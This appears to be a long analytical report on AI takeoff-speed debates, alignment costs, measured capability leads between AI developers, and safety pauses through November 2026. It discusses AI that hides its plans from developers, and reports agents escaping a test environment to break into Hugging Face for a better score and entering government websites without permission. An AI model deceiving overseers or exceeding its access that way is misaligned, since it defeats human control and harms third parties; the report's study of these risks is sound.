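Companies might pay for some of the extra work. One reader of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* pointed out that nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Customers would notice that failure, but an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take control would pass the same commercial tests as an aligned one.

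### Learning from weaker systems

Much of this depends on what comes before the first dangerous system. In February 2018 Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual. He called takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. At the 3% to 4% that Christiano quoted as normal in 2021, doubling takes around 20 years.

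His basic argument was that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build and usually has almost as much effect. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. Investors would therefore have paid for the weaker system first.

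If he is right, a reckless developer has less to gain from being slightly ahead, because its rivals already have systems nearly as capable, which they can use for research and defence. The weaker systems also give everyone a chance to see alignment fail before a failure is fatal.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in online conversations in September 2021, which MIRI published that November. He argued that small changes to a technology can have very large effects. His example was a nuclear reactor, where neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. Someone would have built a slightly worse AI first, but perhaps only hours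 or days earlier.

Christiano answered that AI would speed up research gradually. At some point it would double the whole field's productivity, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after another three. He thought that if a system could improve explosively in a day, another system would have been able to do it in a month several years earlier.

A gradual takeoff gives developers warning but little time to act on it. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, they all fit into two years, and the last few take hours. Christiano accepted that going from AI with a large impact to a completely transformed world would probably take years, and might take only months.

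They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky thought it showed that a well-equipped team could suddenly leap past everyone else. Christiano thought such leaps happened when a large laboratory entered a field previously left to individual programmers, and he expected fewer of them once companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky replied that important prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, often came from outside the projects that received most of the money.

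Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano was certain about takeoff speed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In 2026 an acquaintance reported that Christiano had lowered his probability of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, to 40%. Christiano had also lost a bet with Yudkowsky that AI would not reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since both men had thought a gold-medal performance unlikely, and rapid progress doesn't have to come in one leap.

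The economic definition of takeoff may be part of the problem. The economy is not yet growing 19% a year, so if AGI arrives within the next three years, takeoff will count as fast even if every model was only slightly better than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose control of AI well before economic growth speeds up. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until very late. A careful project needs to know how much time it will have with systems that are useful but not yet dangerous, and economic growth doesn't measure that.

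### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky's most serious objection to learning from weaker systems was that the lessons might be wrong. In a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, he described how this could happen. An AI that realises it would benefit from taking control may at first plot openly. Developers notice and train it to stop. By then the AI may understand how they react to its behaviour, and it hides its plans. The developers see the bad behaviour disappear and conclude that their latest method worked.

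He added that many problems would appear only after an AI could hide problems. If this ability emerges after about half of the problems have appeared, the rest will first appear in systems that can already hide them. Developers can try to produce later problems early in weaker systems, but this helps only if they predict the problems correctly and the solutions still work in stronger systems.

Christiano thought researchers could study deception in advance because they know to expect it. The other problems make no difference unless researchers solve deception, and once they do, they can see those problems and work on them. He also thought training would make it hard for an AI to conceal its abilities for long, because developers constantly reward impressive results and replace systems that don't produce them.

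Christiano denied that alignment would have to survive a single leap from a weak system to a strong one. He argued that developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, and correct it at each stage. Yudkowsky answered that they can't do this with the most dangerous actions, because they would have to let the AI take such an action to find out whether it was harmful. Christiano expected early systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, which would give people more chances to check the work. That makes the leap smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because a combination of harmless tasks can be dangerous.

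Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in the same series, hoped for systems that understood the world better than people without having goals of their own. He asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very widely, without thinking as deeply as a person. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2025, and no disaster has followed. This supports Ngo's hope but is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

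### Agreeing to pay what remains

The other response in Christiano's 2020 talk was that developers may still agree to accept the alignment tax if research cannot remove it. Research that reduces the tax also supports such an agreement, because developers are more likely to keep to it when the tax is small.

His worry from 2016 about defectors shows why the size of the tax matters. Suppose a defector starts with a share *s* of the world's AI resources. Everyone else accepts restrictions that make their resources grow more slowly by a fraction *t*. The defector catches up with all the others combined after

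log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*) / *t* doublings of its own resources

If it starts with 1%, this gives:

| Restrictions slow growth by | Doublings needed | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 66 years | 5.5 years |
| 25% | 27 | 27 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 13 | 13 years | 1.1 years |

If the tax is low and growth is gradual, governments have years to find and stop the defector. They have much less time if the tax is high or takeoff is fast. The calculation also assumes that the defector can't steal from the others, attack them or make a sudden breakthrough. In Yudkowsky's view, the defector wouldn't need to catch up, because even with 1% of the resources it could build the AI that kills everyone.

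Yudkowsky had little faith in agreements. In his 2022 list he wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. If the most powerful developers all held back, weaker ones would still gain that ability later, unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. In the dialogues he cited the slow response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments wouldn't suddenly become competent in a crisis.

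Christiano had drawn a similar lesson from the pandemic. In 2019 he thought it was 50-50 whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and by 2022 he was less confident. But he thought research could help with the politics. If it produced strong evidence that nobody could align prosaic AGI, developers would know they couldn't build it first and catch up on alignment afterwards. He thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered other approaches or the coordination required to hold back.

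Agreement therefore works best when research has already made the tax small. If the tax is large, governments would have to force developers to give up most of what they could otherwise build, which is close to asking them not to build AGI.

### The DeepMind poll

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their views on Yudkowsky's list as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They spoke for themselves, not for the company.

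None of the questions covered how much longer an aligned AGI would take. The closest claim was that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, and the team was divided on it. Three of the four published comments expressed uncertainty, and one mostly disagreed. One person thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might provide more time or even end the period of greatest danger.

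One of the claims the team disagreed with most was that someone must carry out a pivotal act. Members accepted that the dangerous period had to end, but not that a few people had to end it with a single unilateral action. One member mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and added that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another wanted to use AGI to explain the risks, improve regulation and speed up alignment research relative to other AI research.

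Yudkowsky's scientific claims were better received. All the published comments on his claim about the first critical try mostly agreed with it, though two called it misleading for the reason Christiano had given. The team also largely agreed that some problems would appear only in dangerous situations. Members disagreed about how many problems would stay hidden until AI passed some threshold of intelligence, and several expected to be able to produce examples of them before then.

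The team listed the size of the alignment tax among the questions that might explain its disagreements. So in 2022, five years after Yudkowsky wrote his proposition, people working on alignment at a leading laboratory still considered that question open.

Eight people from one team can't represent the field. They also gave a single score for each claim, even though they often accepted a claim but disagreed about how much danger it implied. About a year later, the organiser wrote that she expected the overall pattern to still hold, and that progress in AI governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation.

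### What would separate the two views?

By 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that developers could build AGI without solving alignment, and that they would not get a second try after a catastrophe. Neither was asking for perfection, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could do something that would save the world.

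Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test of their forecasts. Yudkowsky said that 10% economic growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, but he could name almost nothing that would support his own until shortly before the end of the world. Christiano complained that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that past events had proved him right.

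A better test would measure the delay. Before training a much more capable model, a developer could write down which alignment methods it will use and what evidence it will require, then record how long the model takes to meet that standard. If Christiano is right, the time should stay short or fall from one generation to the next, because most of the work carries over. If Yudkowsky is right, the old methods should at some point fail on a new model, forcing the developer to stop and look for others.

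Good behaviour from the stronger model wouldn't show whether lessons from the weaker one carry over, since a model that had learned to hide its plans would also behave well. The developer could have one team secretly train a fault into a copy of the stronger model and ask another team to find it with methods developed on the weaker one. If the second team repeatedly failed, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's view that lessons carry over. Repeated success would support his view, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

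## How large have leads been since 2022?

Besides a record of alignment delays, a careful project needs to know how long its lead would last. Several years of data on leads already exist, because the leading companies release most of their models and outsiders test them.

### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 187 days behind, or just over six months.

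The same model has a shorter lag in other comparisons. CAISI found that it performed similarly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the model with GPT-5.4, from March, using an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7, from April, and the later Opus 4.8.

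| Comparison | Closest American model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Z.ai's own coding results | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |

The answers differ partly because some tests are too easy to separate the models. On 30 advanced high school maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, so that test showed no lag. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

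Developers can also tune their models to public tests, but not to questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Companies release models only every few months, so a follower's model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leading model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. The first compares the follower's model with the leading model that scored closest above it, and the second uses the one that scored closest below it. These two methods bias the estimate in opposite directions. The third fits a smooth line to each side's progress and compares the lines.

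The measured lead depends heavily on what counts as catching up, even with a single set of scores. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch reported that open-weight models were four months behind closed models between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

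A third way to estimate the lead is to assume steady progress. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

### Between the leading American laboratories

A careful project needs a lead over whichever rival is closest, and for the leading American companies that has usually been another American company. Epoch's scores from May 2026 show how long each of three companies took to pass a mark set by one of the others:

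| Model that set the mark | Score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 147.3 | – | 7.1 months | 7.3 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | – | 3.4 months | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.5 | 0.8 months | – | 2.6 months |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 153.7 | – | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |

xAI passed o3 before Google or Anthropic did, with Grok 4 in July 2025, 2.8 months after o3's release. The leader's margin over its nearest rival therefore ranged from about three weeks to three and a half months. Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later.

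These figures are rough, because Epoch's margin of error for each model is several points wide. If a score within one point counts as a match, Google caught up with o3 in two months instead of seven. But the scores clearly got closer together. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models within two weeks of each other, scoring 155.9, 155.3 and 156.6. In April, Meta released one that scored 155.1.

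### Between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months in 2026 is small enough that it could be due to the method.

The newest estimates of the lead are longer, but they come from narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 study in which open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models at answering questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

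*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also measures hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and looked at different models, so their results don't show whether the gap widened again in the autumn.

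This gap matters for safety because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. A model can also be dangerous without being the best. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. If a model half a year behind the leaders can do this, a leading company that reaches such an ability has about half a year before anyone in the world can have it.

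### Between American and Chinese developers

Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. This comparison overlaps heavily with the previous one, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It treats AI models like students taking an exam, and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *δ*, then

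chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to a list of tests, some of them private, before seeing the results. Two months later, CAISI found a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, which suggests that the gap had narrowed a little, though the two models come from different companies and CAISI had changed some of its tests. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

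Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved it 20 times on average.

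The two institutes did not convert these results into a lead in months. Hacking scores may also become a less reliable guide to Chinese progress. In October Moonshot released an upgraded Kimi and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

Several widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in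 China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

A percentage like this can't be converted into a lead, because it depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was 1.5 percentage points behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, where both scored above 90%, but 38 points behind on PortBench.

### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and kept a clear lead for most of a year. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. In the companies' own tests, both did better than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, which puts the nearest rivals 11 to 12 months behind. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 on Epoch's index came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, which is the maximum in Epoch's range.

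OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 is the longest at the frontier since 2022, and much of it came from scale. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. To match that scale, a rival had to raise the money, get the chips and run the training, which takes time even if the method is known.

Followers that waited longer needed much less computing power. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and trained it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. Better methods explain most of this reduction. RAND's report on protecting ideas estimated that they halved the computing power needed every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls to about a sixth in 21 months. DeepSeek-V3 also scored about seven points higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than this trend.

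### How long DeepSeek took to match o1

OpenAI's next big advance was o1, which it trained to reason at length before answering. A preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, and the full model followed in December. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

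People often describe R1 as having matched o1 within weeks or months, but the exact time depends on which models one compares:

| Mark | First Chinese model to reach it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1, December 2024, to within one point | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| o1, December 2024, with a higher score | Alibaba's Qwen3, July 2025 | 7.2 months |

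The original R1 scored about 139 on Epoch's index, between o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143. The lag in general ability was therefore longer than the five weeks between o1's release to developers and R1's release. Still, a company outside the United States had learned to train a reasoning model about four months after the first one appeared. Epoch described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

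This took less time than matching GPT-4 partly because DeepSeek already had a good model to start from. Epoch estimates that adding reasoning training to DeepSeek-V3 increased the total computing power used by only about 20%. A lead that comes from an idea can disappear as soon as someone else has the same idea, if they already have the rest of the system in place.

The case is awkward for MIRI's plan because OpenAI had kept the method secret. But OpenAI had also released a product, and every rival could learn from it that long reasoning worked. Researchers who know that something is possible can stop exploring the alternatives, and a project that released nothing would not give rivals that help.

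### Models that nobody outside has tested

Published lags start from release dates, but a company has each model for some time before it releases it. The real gap is

real lead = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Suppose a rival released an equally capable model 12 months after GPT-4's release, after holding it back for three months. OpenAI's real lead would then have been 16 months. If both companies had held their models back equally long, the real lead would have equaled the 12-month gap between releases.

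OpenAI also announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. xAI passed the released version 2.8 months after it came out and 6.6 months after the announcement. OpenAI changed the model before releasing it, so 6.6 months is an upper estimate of how long its lead lasted by that measure.

A company may also decide not to release a model widely, so a ranking of generally available models can miss its lead. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome test, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But it was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench and behind it on another set of hacking challenges. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore large in one skill and close to zero in others.

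Epoch says its figures for open-weight models probably understate the true gap, both for this reason and because open models do worse on private tests. The estimated lags between American companies could be too large or too small, since each company may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Gaps in computing power

A company with more chips may be ahead of a competitor with an equally good model, because it can serve more customers, run more experiments and, if AI is doing the research, run more copies of the AI researcher. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Kimi K3's benchmark scores don't reflect this shortage, because they don't depend on how many copies of the model Moonshot can run.

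Chinese companies have partly avoided this problem by renting computing power abroad. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) explained that American law limited sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop cloud companies from renting them to Chinese customers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that American laboratories were cracking down on distillation at the same time.

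Moonshot is especially exposed to the US chip restrictions because it trains mainly on rented computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. It normally puts out a major release every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

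Slower releases lengthen a lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A model that is *L* months behind when it comes out is *L* + 1 months behind a month later, because the leaders keep improving. If the next release comes after *R* months, the average lag is

*L* + *R*/2

A developer that releases a model every six months, and is six months behind at each release, is nine months behind on average. If it releases once a year, it is 12 months behind on average and 18 months behind just before each release. The gap for China as a whole would grow less between one developer's releases, because another Chinese company may release a model in that time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models.

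These are all forecasts about a rule that was only days old, and companies may find ways around it. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if the rule works perfectly, it lengthens only the lead over Chinese developers, not the much shorter gaps between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

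### Is following easier than leading?

A follower knows which ideas worked. It can read what the leader publishes, hire people who have worked for the leader, and train on the answers of the leader's model. The lag therefore shows how quickly a rival can catch up with a company that is selling its model. The same rival might have taken much longer alone.

Training estimates give some support to this. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took nearly seven times as much computing power to train. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, that would explain only a factor of about two. Copying and good engineering at DeepSeek could each account for part of the rest. But Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and it might be too high.

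American companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, but in Epoch's data no Chinese company took the lead in three years, even when the gap was only four months. This also suggests that Chinese developers can follow more easily than they can lead, since otherwise one of them would probably have led at some point. But a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

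If a leader stopped to do safety work, a rival that depends on the leader would slow down too, which is the favourable case that Greenblatt and Larsen describe. But an American rival with its own ideas and plenty of chips would keep going, and would probably catch up within the measured lag.

### Compared with one to two years

MIRI asked for a lead of at least a year, and Yudkowsky's standard for adequate resources was a two-year lead. With GPT-4, OpenAI was close to a year ahead of its American rivals and more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. No public lead at the frontier has reached two years. In Epoch's scores for 2025 and early 2026, leads over the nearest rival were at most three and a half months. Adding four months for a model held back before release brings the maximum to seven and a half months.

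CAISI estimated in 2026 that the American lead over China was six to eight months, which is closer to what MIRI wanted. But an American company that spent six months on safety work could stay level with the best Chinese developer and still fall behind two or three American competitors. The American companies could use the national lead for safety only if they slowed down together or the government made them.

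These are gaps between companies that sell their models. Rivals of the closed project Yudkowsky describes could not copy its answers or learn from its products which ideas worked, so its lead could last longer than OpenAI's lead with o1.

But without income from customers, a closed project could fall behind on computing power even while it was ahead on ideas. Secrecy also wouldn't stop others from discovering the same ideas independently, which may happen soon when several companies are at almost the same level. The close scores of 2026 fit Hanson's 2008 view, that AI would advance through many small improvements spread across many groups, better than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a decisive insight. But those scores come only from groups that took part in the market, so they don't show what a well-funded secret project might do.

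A closed project could still measure its lead by running the same tests on its own models and its rivals', as long as the rivals kept releasing theirs. It would have to allow for whatever they were holding back. If they stopped releasing their best models too, it would have to guess the size of its lead when planning its safety work.

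## Have developers spent their leads on safety?

A company spends a lead on safety when it does safety work while letting its rivals come closer. It can delay the release of a finished model, or it can delay training or using the next one. A company that delays release loses customers but keeps the model away from people who might misuse it. Delaying training reduces the company's technical lead, but delaying release may not reduce it at all, because the company can still use the finished model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

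Yudkowsky was mainly worried about the period before release, when developers have an AGI in the building that they can't yet trust. Until July 2026, the best-known delays did nothing to postpone that period:

| Delay | Length | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | 9 months | release of the full model |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022–23 | 10 to 12 months | release |
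| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months | release |
| OpenAI, open-weight model, 2025 | 1 to 2 months | release |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos, 2026 | about 2 months | general release |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for some work | some training and internal use |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | until it had more safeguards | training of its most advanced models, and one release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | at least 6 weeks | pretraining, and general releases |

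### From GPT-2 to the one-week test

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only smaller versions, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake or abusive text. By August, two computer science graduates had trained their own copy. OpenAI published the full model in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls the worry "misplaced", but in *Our principles* (2026) he also credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models in stages so that society has time to adapt.

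Anthropic gave up more with its first Claude. According to its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as part of a policy of not speeding up AI progress. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is the clearest early case of a company using a lead for safety research. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to have the first popular chatbot, and it delayed the race between chatbots by a few months at most.

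OpenAI said it spent six of the seven months between training GPT-4 and releasing it on alignment and testing. It also hired forecasters to predict how the release would affect competition. They thought waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race, but OpenAI did not wait. Microsoft had already put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023. The nearest rivals matched GPT-4 11 to 12 months after its release. If they had kept to the same dates, OpenAI could have waited the extra six months and still been first.

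OpenAI could also have spent its lead by giving more computing power to safety research. In 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power to a team led by Leike and Sutskever, but Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to that amount. Leike left the same month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

By then OpenAI was also testing its models for less time. The Washington Post reported that it squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. OpenAI's safety documentation shows that outside testers had access to the preview of o1 for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days with new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities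 were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible and would explain some of the change. But OpenAI's lead over its nearest rivals had also fallen from most of a year to a few months. These reports fit the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which predicts that a leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

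OpenAI was more patient in the summer of 2025 with a model whose weights anyone could download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Altman announced a second delay within four weeks, for extra tests of high-risk areas, and pointed out that nobody can take weights back after releasing them. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K2 model that week, and OpenAI released its model's weights in August.

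### Mythos and the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic kept it from the general public until June, when it released a safer version and described itself as "deliberately more conservative" than usual, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 also in April. Limiting access to Mythos gave people time to fix some of the flaws, but Anthropic could still use the model in its own research.

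Delaying release isn't enough to prevent harm. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a better score. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. No outside user was involved, so delaying release would not have prevented any of this.

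OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the breach, it stopped its research systems from running its best models wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and tests continued.

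This resembles one of the delays on Yudkowsky's list, in which a careful project stops after a surprise while its programmers find the cause. OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI also had a separate reason to go slowly. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links safeguards to dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development until it had stronger protections. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". Yet OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five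 weeks after the warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model was so popular that OpenAI had to stop selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan.

Dupré says Anthropic and Meta also discovered breaches by their own agents after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Not For Private Gain questions how quickly OpenAI resumed training the same models after only partial repairs. The group argues that OpenAI owes a fuller account because it made safety commitments to state attorneys general when it changed its legal structure.

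A second pause followed in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and promised to resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman had said earlier that month that putting safety first would have downsides but be worth it.

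These pauses show that a leading company will stop some of its training when something goes visibly wrong. They are weaker evidence of how a company would handle the failures MIRI feared most. Those failures might give no warning before they become irreversible, so a project that waits for an incident before pausing depends on the first incident being small.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

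Anthropic announced its own delay without being prompted by an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and lists what the company had already done.

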